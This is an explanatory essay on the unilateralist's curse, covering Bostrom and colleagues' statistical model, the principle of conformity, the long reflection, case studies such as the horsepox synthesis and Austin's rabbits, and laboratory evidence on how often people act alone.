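# The unilateralist's curse and lone defection from collective restraint

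## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take an action too often when any member can take it alone and each relies only on their own estimate of its value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with a hypothetical example. Suppose any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation considers this separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases the aerosols, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

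The twentieth nation need not be reckless or greedy, and may have studied the question as carefully as the others did. But its estimate of the cooling's value was the highest of the twenty, and only the highest estimate matters because one nation can cool the planet even if the other nineteen refuse. Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, in which any single member of a group can take (or block) a step whatever the others think. They assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it, and that "value" means contribution to the common good. So the nations all think the cooling should serve everyone, but disagree about how good it would be.

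### The model

Let V be the true value of the step, positive if it would make the world better and negative if it would make it worse, and let N be the number of actors able to take it. Nobody observes V, so each actor forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each actor follows the naive rule of acting if and only if its own estimate is positive.

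Take a step with V = −1. An actor will see a positive value in it only if their error exceeds +1. Write F for the cumulative distribution function of the errors, that is, the probability that an error falls below a given size. The chance of the mistake is then

p = 1 − F(−V),

which comes to 15.9%. For the group to hold back, every one of the N actors must separately avoid the mistake, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^N. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

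P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Actors (N) | Somebody takes a step with V = −1 | Somebody takes a step with V = −2 | Nobody takes a step with V = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | practically never |

Bostrom and colleagues describe the risk at V = −1 as passing 50% with just four actors. Their formula puts four a hair under the line, and the fifth actor carries it over. With twenty, the number in the climate story, the bad step is close to certain. (A split of nineteen to one suggests a step somewhat worse than this. At V = −1 about three nations in twenty would typically be in favour. A single enthusiast fits best with a V of about −1.6, and even then somebody would act nearly two times in three.)

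The last column of the table shows why the two kinds of mistake do not cancel out, although the errors are symmetric. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) explain in a note to the working-paper version of *The Unilateralist’s Curse* that one mistaken actor is enough to bring about a bad step, whereas a good step fails only if every actor is too cautious. Extra actors therefore help when the step is good, but only a little, because a lone actor already takes it 84% of the time. When the step is bad, the losses keep growing as actors are added. On average, a group of N naive actors obtains V × (1 − F(−V)^N), which is close to V when V is positive and approaches V as N grows when V is negative, so a large enough group does nearly everything that anyone proposes, good or bad.

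These percentages assume that the step is good or bad by a stated amount, so they do not show how many of the steps people actually contemplate are bad. They also depend on the spread of opinion. At V = −3, even twenty actors go wrong less than 3% of the time, so the curse mainly affects steps whose badness is about as large as the errors people make in judging them. The working paper proves that P approaches 100% as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the step is worse than that maximum, in which case nobody ever makes a big enough mistake and the risk stays at zero. The percentages also assume that the actors' errors are independent. If all twenty nations had relied on one climate model and inherited exactly the same error from it, they would all have made the same choice, and the risk would have dropped to the 15.9% of a single actor.

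### Why honest and unbiased actors still go wrong

The curse arises even when everyone wants the common good, as everyone in the model does. Selfish actors can go wrong in further ways, because what benefits them may not serve the common good and because they can also overestimate their private gain.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an example. In 1939 he saw that uranium fission might sustain a chain reaction and produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Trying to do what was best for everyone, he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the bomb, after coming to think he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues consider it too soon to say whether his disclosure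 was a mistake.

The curse also doesn't require any individual to lean towards action. Suppose every actor is a pessimist who underrates the step by one standard deviation. The typical actor then values a step with V = −1 at −2, and p falls to 2.3%. With twenty such actors, there is still a 37% chance that at least one acts. Bostrom and colleagues grant in the working paper that the curse might sometimes usefully offset a shared pessimism, though they suspect such cases are rare.

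The harm comes from selection, an effect economists have long known in auctions as the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, each makes its own estimate, and the highest bidder, who gets the field, is usually one that overestimated. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner has paid more than all the other participants thought the field was worth. The more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one has made a large error. A unilateralist situation has the same structure, except that each actor wants what is good for all rather than a bargain for itself.

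The remedy is also similar, up to a point. Experienced bidders shade their bids, offering what the field would be worth *given that they won*, which is less than their first estimate. Similarly, an actor can ask what the step would be worth in the case where their choice is decisive, which is when nobody else would act, and go ahead only if their estimate is well above zero.

The curse is consistent with the idea that many heads are better than one, classically stated in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem usually concerns a majority vote on a yes-or-no question. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters increases. Bostrom and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of averages and call the curse its obverse. When V = −1, the average of five actors' estimates has the wrong sign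 only 1.3% of the time, and with twenty actors the figure is about four in a million. But the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.2 standard deviations on average with five actors and by 1.9 with twenty. A larger group therefore knows more, collectively, about whether to cool the planet, but is also more likely to cool it by mistake if each member can act alone, because the outcome then depends only on the most optimistic estimate.

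### When one actor can block

The curse has a mirror image when a good outcome requires everyone's participation, because any one member can then prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promises to release the god Baldr if all things, alive and dead, shed a tear for him. All do except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

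Treaties that every signatory must ratify have this form, and so do resolutions of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members holds a veto. Some vetoes no doubt reflect only national interest. But when the United States in 2011 vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks, a claim about the common good that the other members evidently assessed differently.

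The arithmetic is the same with the sign of V reversed. If a step has V = +1 and needs the consent of five parties, each of whom objects when their own estimate is negative, somebody will wrongly block it 57.8% of the time. With twenty parties the figure is again 96.8%. Requiring unanimity therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the group would take too few good steps instead of too many bad ones. Voting rules between the two extremes, such as a simple majority, do much better in the model.

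Bostrom and colleagues propose one rule for both cases, which they call the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone who acts for the common good in a unilateralist situation should lower their chance of acting (or blocking) alone until, if everyone did the same, the group would have no expected bias towards action or inaction. Nobody has to think the others are right, and the paper's slogan for those who follow the principle by deferring to the group is "comply in action, defy in thought."

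### Irreversible steps and the long reflection

The curse can arise even when people can undo what they have done. The group then wastes resources on reversing the action, or two camps waste them by repeatedly doing and undoing it. The curse is much worse when the step is irreversible, meaning that the affected parties could not undo its main effects even with all their resources. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and Australians have regretted the introduction but still not managed to remove them a century and a half later.

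As that case suggests, "irreversible" rarely means physically impossible to reverse. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that many small local choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within a few decades to changes that a society could reverse only at enormous cost. He considers this kind of irreversibility common.

An irreversible step destroys option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information, while waiting preserves it. Suppose a step has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and further study would settle which. Acting now is worth 2 on average. Studying first, and acting only if the result is good, is worth 6. The difference of 4 is the option value of waiting, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

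The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have applied this reasoning to civilisation as a whole. In Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then enters a long reflection, during which it avoids irreversible choices, such as redesigning human biology, while it works out what future to aim for. It sets about achieving its potential only afterwards. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* adds spreading across the stars and locking in a set of values to the list of such choices, and recommends many centuries of reflection first (quoted in Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, 2022). Other proposals for the length of the reflection range from tens of thousands of years to a million. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one version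 of a broader aim, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He lists preserving options among the conditions for such a society.

The periods sound extravagant, but by Ord's reckoning the delay is cheap. Galaxies are receding beyond our reach, and each year of waiting loses about one part in five billion of what humanity could ever attain. At that rate a million years of reflection would cost 0.02%. (This leaves out what the people alive during the wait would have to forgo, which may be a good deal.)

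Humanity holds this option in common, so any capable actor can use it up for everyone. If nineteen nations reflect and the twentieth launches self-copying probes towards other galaxies, the period of keeping choices open ends for all twenty, just as it would if none had reflected. Ord recognises this problem. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he remarks that if one country holds off on developing a technology, others may run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. In his book of the same name, he suggests that existential security might need only the minimum binding international constraints that would stop actors "in one or two countries" from jeopardising everybody's future. *For A Deep Reflection*, a more recent defence of his idea, also opposes leaving the transformation of the universe to the accidental and unplanned decisions of private actors.

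The requirement gets stricter over time because an actor who refrains this year can reconsider next year. The exponent in the formula therefore has to be the number of actors multiplied by the number of occasions. With twenty actors, each with a one in ten thousand chance per year of deciding to take the step, the chance that all of them would refrain for a thousand years would be about 14% if their judgements were independent each year. Real judgements persist from year to year, so this calculation overstates the risk for any fixed set of actors, but over a thousand years the actors change too.

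The reverse problem could arise in ending the reflection. Hanson warns that if ending it requires a strong consensus, any small group could veto every proposal to stop, and the reflection might go on forever.

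## Recognising a situation in which one actor can settle the matter

The principle of conformity can only help people who notice that they are in a unilateralist situation. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that might merit moral consideration, lists the conditions to look for and illustrates them with ten imaginary organisations. All ten want to prevent such systems from being mistreated, and each judges hard questions correctly 90% of the time. They separately consider whether to raise the issue in national politics now or wait until the science is further along. Waiting is better, and nine organisations see this, but the tenth disagrees and starts a campaign.

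If their judgements are independent, the chance that nobody errs is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The most likely outcome, at 39%, is that exactly one organisation is mistaken, as in the story.

The example meets every condition in the essay. The organisations share a goal, any of them can act whatever the others think, and the step matters to the goal. Their judgements are fallible, and each organisation acts on its own. Real cases rarely fit so neatly, but the curse is a concern even when the conditions hold only approximately.

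### Questions to ask

It helps to first state exactly which step is in question. Gene drives, for example, make nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, so that the gene can spread through a wild population. Bostrom and colleagues point out that one person could release an altered organism and another could publish the instructions for making it. Different people can take these two steps, so whether one actor can settle the matter has to be judged separately for each.

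One test of whether the actors want the same thing is whether they would still disagree if they had the same information and reasoned without mistakes. Another is whether they would mind someone else acting first. Assuming the step is worth the same whoever takes it, somebody who cares only about the common good shouldn't mind, so a person who would be dismayed has something else at stake.

The curse also depends on one actor being able to settle the matter, and sometimes an actor only appears able to. Armstrong imagines a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising drug molecule but also flags possible side effects. Many competitors are screening molecules too, so the most optimistic of them will probably put forward some bad ones. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly still pass the molecule on, because many later stages of drug development exist only to find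 such dangers. The curse would matter much more at the final stage, when nobody is left to catch a mistake.

The actors' judgements have to be fallible, since nobody takes a bad step by mistake if its value is obvious. They also have to be at least partly independent. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people follow one religion and take their opinion on a topic from the same guru, so that together they contribute only one judgement. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises that it also matters whether the actors follow only their own estimates. If everyone already allows for the possibility of being the lone optimist, extra caution may make the group too timid.

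How much a mistake matters depends on whether anyone can undo the step and who suffers from it. According to the digital minds essay, the freedom to act alone can be a net benefit when the drawbacks are minor and easy to reverse, or when the actor bears them and everyone shares the benefits. Innovators often fit the second description. Armstrong argues that a market society depends on them pursuing projects that most people may think, usually correctly, are worthless.

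The last question is how many others could have taken the step and why they didn't. Scher's *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation* lists some possible reasons. The others may expect different consequences, value the same consequences differently, or know something they can't share. They may also like the idea but have better things to do, or never have given it much thought. Only those who considered the step and rejected it as harmful provide evidence against it. People who haven't thought of it yet provide no evidence about its value, but they add to the number who might take it later. That number can be hard to establish because, as Bostrom and colleagues note in the working paper, the participants may not know of each other's existence.

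### When two or three actors are enough

A similar problem can arise when a step takes more than one person. In another example from the digital minds essay, no single advocate can start an AI rights movement, but any two can. Most advocates see that starting one now would do harm, but two disagree and go ahead. The table shows the probability that enough advocates would make this mistake if each had an independent 10% chance of making it.

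| Number of advocates | One is enough | Two are needed | Three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | 32% |
| 30 | 96% | 82% | 59% |

Needing one or two partners in order to act is a good safeguard in a small group but a poor one in a large group. The percentages are based on the assumption that those who favour the step find one another, which may be easy if they look. But would-be partners have to talk to each other, and one may dissuade the other.

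### Four problems that look like the curse

Problems other than the unilateralist's curse can also end with one actor doing what everyone else opposes. The usual remedies for the curse are to consult others, demand stronger evidence before acting, vote, or defer to the group. These mostly work by keeping one person's mistaken estimate from deciding the outcome, so they may fail when nobody has made a mistake.

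In a race for private gain, the actors may all agree that the step is harmful. Suppose two companies each think a product is too dangerous to sell, but expect to go bankrupt if the other sells it first. Neither has overestimated the product's value to the world, so there is no misjudgment for consultation or self-doubt to correct. Even a unanimous vote to hold back wouldn't stop either company from cheating. Fines could help, and so could inspections that let each company check on the other. Removing the capability could also help, and it works whatever the actor's motive.

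A conflict of values is harder to tell apart from the curse. Scher imagines four AI developers who agree that releasing a system carries a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise greatly improve life. Three hold back because they think extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today. The fourth counts only those deaths and releases the system. Scher treats this as a case of the curse, which makes sense if there is a correct answer about how bad extinction would be and all four are trying to estimate it. But if they care about different things, sharing evidence won't resolve their disagreement, and being outnumbered gives the fourth no reason to doubt itself.

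The developers could still vote as a fair way to settle the matter, but not as a way to find the right answer. They could also bargain. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes two organisations that favour incompatible campaigns but agree that running both at once would be worse than running neither. Each can agree to give up its own campaign if the other does the same.

A free driver is an actor who can cheaply impose an effect on everyone, so the one who wants the most of it sets the level. In one version of the aerosol example, all twenty nations have the same accurate climate forecast. Nineteen want at most half a degree of cooling, but one very hot country would benefit from a full degree and can produce it alone. That country sets the level without making any mistake, so neither a better forecast nor more humility would change its decision. A binding vote on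 the amount of cooling could still help, and so could paying the hot country to accept less.

Ordinary harm to third parties is different again. A factory that pollutes a river harms people who never agreed to it, and so does a lone actor under the curse. The digital minds essay therefore treats the curse as a special case of a negative externality, but adds that the curse's remedies don't reliably work where the parties share no goals. The factory's owner may know exactly how much damage the pollution does, so asking other factory owners for advice wouldn't help, and a vote among those able to pollute would leave out the people downstream. Making the owner pay for the damage is more promising, but liability has less effect on a sincere altruist who is confident that no damage will occur.

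### Horsepox

In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta made the horsepox virus from scratch. Their funder, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, hoped to turn it into a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in humans, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus, and critics feared the work would help someone recreate smallpox. In *Horsepox synthesis* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, with one scientist out of a hundred pursuing research that ought to be left alone.

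Evans and his funder needed only the usual approvals to make the virus. Evans told the World Health Organization's smallpox committee only afterwards. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the committee, called it "a unilateral act", according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018).

Publishing also required a journal's consent, so this is closer to a case where two actors are enough. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). The authors needed only one journal to accept, so each additional journal they could try improved their chances. NPR also reported that the chair of *PLOS One*'s review panel knew Evans well and that the panel consulted no outside security experts, so its judgement may not have been very independent of the authors'.

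The people involved probably didn't all have the same goal, either. Both sides wanted to keep smallpox from returning, but Tonix also stood to profit from a vaccine. If regulators approved it, the company could receive a government voucher that it might sell for hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans knew that a US government agency held a natural sample of horsepox, but told NPR that forgotten restrictions on it might have prevented Tonix from selling the vaccine. He said he would gain nothing personally from sales. The head of Tonix said he hadn't known the sample was available and wouldn't have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had.

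Experts disagree about whether the horsepox work was a mistake. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, argue that talented scientists could already have learned what they needed from published research, and that few people have the necessary skills and facilities. They would rather regulate dangerous viruses than the techniques for making them, which they expect to help with new vaccines and cancer treatments. They also note that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, also conclude that such work will remain difficult after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of people.

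Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, finds the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker. Evans told the WHO committee that the work was also meant to show that a poxvirus could be recreated. But *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?* notes, citing Lewis, that there were other ways to warn policymakers.

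In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) leaves open whether the benefits of the work justified its risks. He argues that other experts could have suggested safer ways to obtain the same benefits if they had known about the plan. Sharing the plan is a suitable remedy for the curse, but it would have left the commercial reason for making a new virus in place. If the work was a mistake, both the curse and private gain probably contributed.

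### Austin's rabbits

Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia was more clearly a mistake, but it fits the curse less well, because other settlers hadn't all held back. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (2022), a genetic study, reports that numerous earlier introductions had failed to spread. It suggests that Austin's rabbits succeeded because their wild ancestry suited them better to the environment. The outcome therefore depended on which rabbits arrived rather than on who was most optimistic about them. Anyone who asked in 1859 why nobody else had released rabbits would have learned that others had, with little effect.

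Researchers have also disputed whether the rabbit invasion had a single origin. Some recent studies traced it to several independent introductions, but according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australia rabbit plague puzzle*, those studies didn't sample the ancestral European and domestic populations. Either way, Austin seems to have wanted hunting and a reminder of home more than any benefit to Australia. His case therefore looks more like ordinary harm to third parties than the unilateralist's curse, and import controls would have been a better remedy than modesty about his own judgement.

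### The *Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

At the end of the 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the explanation. Bostrom and colleagues write that probably only four governments had known the mechanism until then, and that each had chosen to keep it secret. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by letting a security elite make nuclear policy without enough public scrutiny. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa acquire the bomb, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk.

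One article was enough to disclose the mechanism, and nobody could undo the disclosure. The four governments' silence is weaker evidence against disclosure than the silence of four disinterested judges would be, because each government had a national interest in keeping the weapon rare and might have stayed silent even if it thought disclosure would be good for the world. Four is also too low for N, because if a magazine's staff could piece the mechanism together, other people presumably could too.

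Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing the article was a mistake. The answer depends on whether it brought any country closer to a hydrogen bomb and whether it made nuclear policy more open. Even people who agreed on both points might weigh them differently.

### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

Someone who accuses an opponent of falling for the unilateralist's curse may just want a different outcome. An editor who cares most about public scrutiny and an official who cares most about secrecy could agree on every fact and still disagree about publishing. Telling the editor to allow for error would then amount to asking one side to give in. Asking each of them what evidence would change their mind helps show whether they disagree about facts or priorities. If neither can name any, a bargain or a fair procedure would probably help them more than humility.

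It is also suspicious when someone worries about lone actors but never about lone objectors, who can be just as mistaken.

People sometimes use the label "unilateralist's curse" in place of an argument. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* urges advocates of inaction to argue from specific harms instead of vague heuristics that reinforce people's natural deference. It also argues that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor where the dangers are widely understood, as with weapons technology. That is questionable, since Esvelt points out that a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release dangerous information. But the demand for specific harms is fair, because the formula for the curse can't show that a step is bad.

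A bad outcome does not prove that the curse caused it. Someone who was the only person able to act might have made the same mistake, and the curse is only the additional risk that arises when more people are able to make it.

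## How often people act when they should hold back

The percentages in the model of the curse are based on the assumption that everyone follows the naive rule. Real people might allow for the possibility that they are the lone optimist, which would make the curse much weaker. Bostrom and colleagues question whether such sophisticated reasoning is practical, but *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* suggests that many people, or at least some firms, already reason this way by default.

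Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. (The lead author, Joshua Lewis, is not the Lewis who wrote about horsepox, though this paper also opens with that example.) Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to written scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In each case, everyone who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it.

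Participants usually acted too often. Many went ahead when their own information only slightly favored acting, even though others might have known more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome discouraged people from acting, but this effect was typically weaker.

The professionals' answers matter because people in their jobs face these decisions. But answering a scenario has no consequences for them, and a doctor or AI researcher at work has to deal with colleagues, superiors and lawyers.

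### The two-box game

One of the games is simple enough to solve exactly. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a simulation written for a course in 2025, reproduces the game's rules and approximates the participants' choices.

One of two boxes, A and B, contains a prize for the whole group, and each is equally likely to hold it. The group opens A by default but must open B if even one player chooses B.

Each player privately receives a hint pointing to one of the boxes. The hint's strength, between 51% and 100%, is the probability that it is correct. Players commit in advance to a threshold, the weakest hint towards B on which they would act.

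A person playing alone should act on any hint towards B, because even a 51% hint beats a coin toss. With more players, one player's choice matters only if nobody else chooses B, and the others' silence is evidence that the prize is in A. If everyone uses the same threshold T, written as a fraction, the best value for the group satisfies

T/(1 − T) × (T/(2 − T))^(N − 1) = 1.

The first factor is the odds in favour of B for a player whose hint is exactly at the threshold. The second reduces those odds once for each of the other N − 1 players who stayed silent. At the best threshold the two boxes are equally likely, so the player has no reason to prefer either. The best threshold is also an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could improve the group's chances by changing only their own threshold.

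The table shows this threshold for several group sizes. The other columns give the probability that the group opens B when the prize is in A, depending on the threshold everyone uses.

| Players | Best threshold | Wrongly open B if all act on any hint | Wrongly open B if all use 76% | Wrongly open B if all use the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 44% | 11% | 21% |
| 3 | 74% | 58% | 16% | 19% |
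| 4 | 79% | 68% | 21% | 17% |
| 10 | 89% | 94% | 45% | 12% |
| 20 | 93% | over 99% | 69% | 9% |

The 76% column is there because that is roughly what people chose, whatever the size of the group. In Baldava's approximation, the average threshold is 75.8% for three people playing for a cent, and each extra player raises it by only 0.025 percentage points. Going from two players to ten therefore adds 0.2 points, when it should add about 22. (Baldava's own curve for the equilibrium gives about 66% for two players and 90% for ten, close to the exact solution.)

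So the participants wanted fairly strong evidence before acting, whereas the naive rule would have had them act on any hint towards B. But they didn't require stronger evidence when more people could act. With ten players, a 76% threshold halves the naive rule's rate of wrong openings, but the rate is still almost four times what it could be.

The benefit of a low threshold is that the group rarely misses a prize in B. But counting both kinds of mistake, ten players using a 76% threshold would find the prize 77% of the time, compared with 89% at the best threshold. Twenty would find it only 65% of the time. One person alone, following every hint, would find it 75% of the time, so the twenty would do better to let one randomly chosen member decide.

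Even these figures somewhat understate how often people wrongly act, because they assume that everyone uses the same threshold. Baldava represents people's choices as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. With that spread, the boldest players do a disproportionate share of the damage, and a group of ten would wrongly open B more than half the time.

The 76% average is almost exactly the middle of the range players could choose from, so people who didn't understand the game and picked numbers haphazardly would produce a similar average, whatever the group size. Haphazard choices can't fully explain the result, since thresholds rose when the prize was larger. But they could explain part of it, so the game is better evidence that people fail to adjust for the number of actors than that they have a settled standard of about 76%.

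The game isolates the curse because everyone gains or loses together and knows the odds. Governments and laboratories rarely know how many others could act, and they can often investigate further before deciding. In the game, a mistake also loses as much as a missed opportunity of the same kind, which is not usually true elsewhere. If wrongly opening B did more harm than wrongly opening A, the best thresholds would all be higher than those in the table.

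### Responsibility aversion

With two players, people were too cautious. They waited for a 76% hint when 67% would have been best. With three players they were about right, and with four or more they were too bold.

Lewis and colleagues attribute such caution to responsibility aversion. People sometimes decline to take a step that looks desirable because they alone would be to blame if it turned out badly. This aversion reduces excessive action when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

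Raising the prize from one cent to one dollar increased thresholds by 4.4 points in Baldava's approximation, to about 80%. A larger prize gives players no strategic reason to raise their thresholds. The group gets either the prize or nothing, so the best threshold is the one that makes winning most likely, regardless of the prize's value or the players' aversion to risk. At 80%, groups of up to four are too cautious, and groups of five or more are too bold. Ten players would still wrongly open B about a third of the time.

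An experiment on killing mice also suggests that people are more careful when the outcome depends on them. Falk, Neuber and Szech found that the more participants believed their own choice would decide the outcome, the less often they chose to have mice killed. In the group version, where responsibility was diffuse, all the mice died. The participants stood to gain money from the killing, so this isn't an example of the curse, but the way responsibility weakened in a group is relevant to the curse too.

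If responsibility aversion works the same way outside the laboratory, it should restrain a handful of governments considering geoengineering more than it restrains thousands of scientists able to publish a dangerous method, but that is a large extrapolation from an experiment with a dollar prize. It may also restrain those governments too much, because fear of blame can stop people from taking good steps as well as bad ones, though a government may also expect blame for doing nothing.

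### Do people reason about the decisive case?

To choose a better threshold, players have to consider what they could infer from the others holding back if their own choice were decisive. That requires reasoning about what other people know, which is difficult even when everyone wants the same outcome.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020), studied this difficulty with a game about two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time. They do best if both go to the canteen before nine, slightly worse if both go to their offices, and worst if they split up. Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't safely go to the canteen, because the other may arrive at 9:00, when it is too late for the canteen. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't safely go either, because the other may arrive at 8:50 and face that problem. The same argument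 applies to every earlier time.

The best strategy under the experiment's payoffs is always to go to the office. Players who arrived early usually went to the canteen anyway, and only 46 of 340 online pairs finished with any money left. The game shows how badly people can do when a good decision depends on what someone else may not know. It doesn't measure the unilateralist's curse, because the two colleagues have to coordinate, whereas one person can decide the outcome in a unilateralist situation.

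Experiments on juries come closer. When a conviction requires unanimity, one juror can block it, as in the blocking version of the curse. A juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they probably have evidence of guilt, which may outweigh the juror's own evidence of innocence.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this with groups of three and six. Each participant received a private clue about the right verdict, and clues were correct 70% of the time. In equilibrium, participants whose clue suggested innocence should vote to convict 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of six. They actually did so about a third of the time in the smaller groups and just under half the time in the larger ones. So people responded to group size, unlike in the two-box game, but much less than the equilibrium predicts.

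*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites this experiment as evidence that individuals take the strategic considerations into account, but notes that the theory predicted the groups' verdicts less well. For groups of six, the theory predicts a higher rate of wrongful convictions under unanimity (about 19%) than under majority rule (about 7%), but unanimity produced fewer. Small departures from equilibrium by individual jurors can evidently have a large effect on the group's verdict.

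The best evidence that people correct for the problem comes from oil companies. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) compared companies' bids for offshore drilling leases that the US government sold between 1954 and 1970 with what the tracts turned out to be worth. The bids were consistent with companies allowing for the winner's curse.

This is encouraging because the bidders were large organisations making real, expensive decisions. But a company that overestimates an oil field loses its own money, finds out after drilling, and can bid differently next time. A laboratory that publishes something dangerous may never learn whether it contributed to an attack, and most of the victims would be other people. If the step is irreversible, there may be no chance to do better. The auctions therefore show that organisations can avoid this kind of mistake, but under conditions that make it unusually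 easy to learn how.

### Costly steps and conflicting aims

A player gives up nothing by choosing box B. When acting requires a sacrifice, a larger group doesn't necessarily act more often, because people may leave it to someone else. Campos-Mercade (2020) examined cases where a good outcome requires at least one person to make a sacrifice, using a laboratory experiment and field data on the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less when others are present. One person alone was more likely than a group to produce the good outcome if most people were moral, but less likely if most were immoral.

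A government that thinks cooling the planet would be good for everyone might similarly hope that another government will pay for it. Having many capable actors is therefore most worrying when the step is cheap, or when whoever takes it first gets some credit. The comparison with bystanders is imperfect, because they mostly agreed about what would be good and differed in how much they would give up for it.

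Abatayo and colleagues (2020) tested the free-driver problem, in which geoengineering goes too far because countries want different temperatures, in a laboratory. Participants with different preferred levels of cooling could each add to the total, and the total exceeded the level that was best for the group. Nobody had to estimate an unknown value, so the unilateralist's curse did not cause the excess.

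The researchers then let participants counteract one another's cooling. This made payoffs much more unequal and caused heavy losses instead of restoring a sensible compromise. The losses were worse in larger groups than in pairs. The experiment is informative about the incentives that geoengineering creates, but real governments must also consider treaties, sanctions and possible war, any of which could make them more restrained or the conflict more destructive.

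### When the actor is itself a group

States and laboratories usually make decisions in groups, which could change how willing they are to act. *Paternalism in Groups* (2023) reports that groups intervened in someone else's choices less than individuals did. Even the first proposal in a group's discussion was less likely to be an intervention, which suggests that people who would have intervened alone were reluctant to propose it in a group. According to the chat logs, neither persuasion among members nor more stubborn arguments from opponents of intervention explained the difference.

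The same reluctance could keep an overoptimistic scientist from suggesting a dangerous experiment to colleagues, or keep a worried colleague from objecting once the group seemed to favour it. Many people find overriding another person's choice distasteful in itself, so the result may not carry over to publishing research or launching a technology.

How a group makes decisions matters too. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, studied conflicts in which each side can bluff and may lose if its opponent doesn't give way. Teams decided by voting, and the researchers varied the payoffs, team size and voting rule. The teams didn't behave as standard theory predicts for perfectly rational players. So even an accurate measure of individual officials' caution wouldn't be enough to predict what their government would do.

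### The Petrov Day button

An informal test took place on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Its users commemorate 26 September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. From 2019 to 2022, the forum's organisers marked the day by giving users the ability to take down its home page.

| Year | Who could take down the page | What happened |
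|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 users with launch codes | Nobody did |
| 2020 | 270 users with launch codes | One user entered the codes and the page went down |
| 2021 | 100 users on LessWrong and 100 on its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum, each able to take down the other site's page | Nobody did |
| 2022 | Any user with a high enough reputation score, with the required score falling through the day | The page went down |

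In 2023 the organisers replaced the button with a poll.

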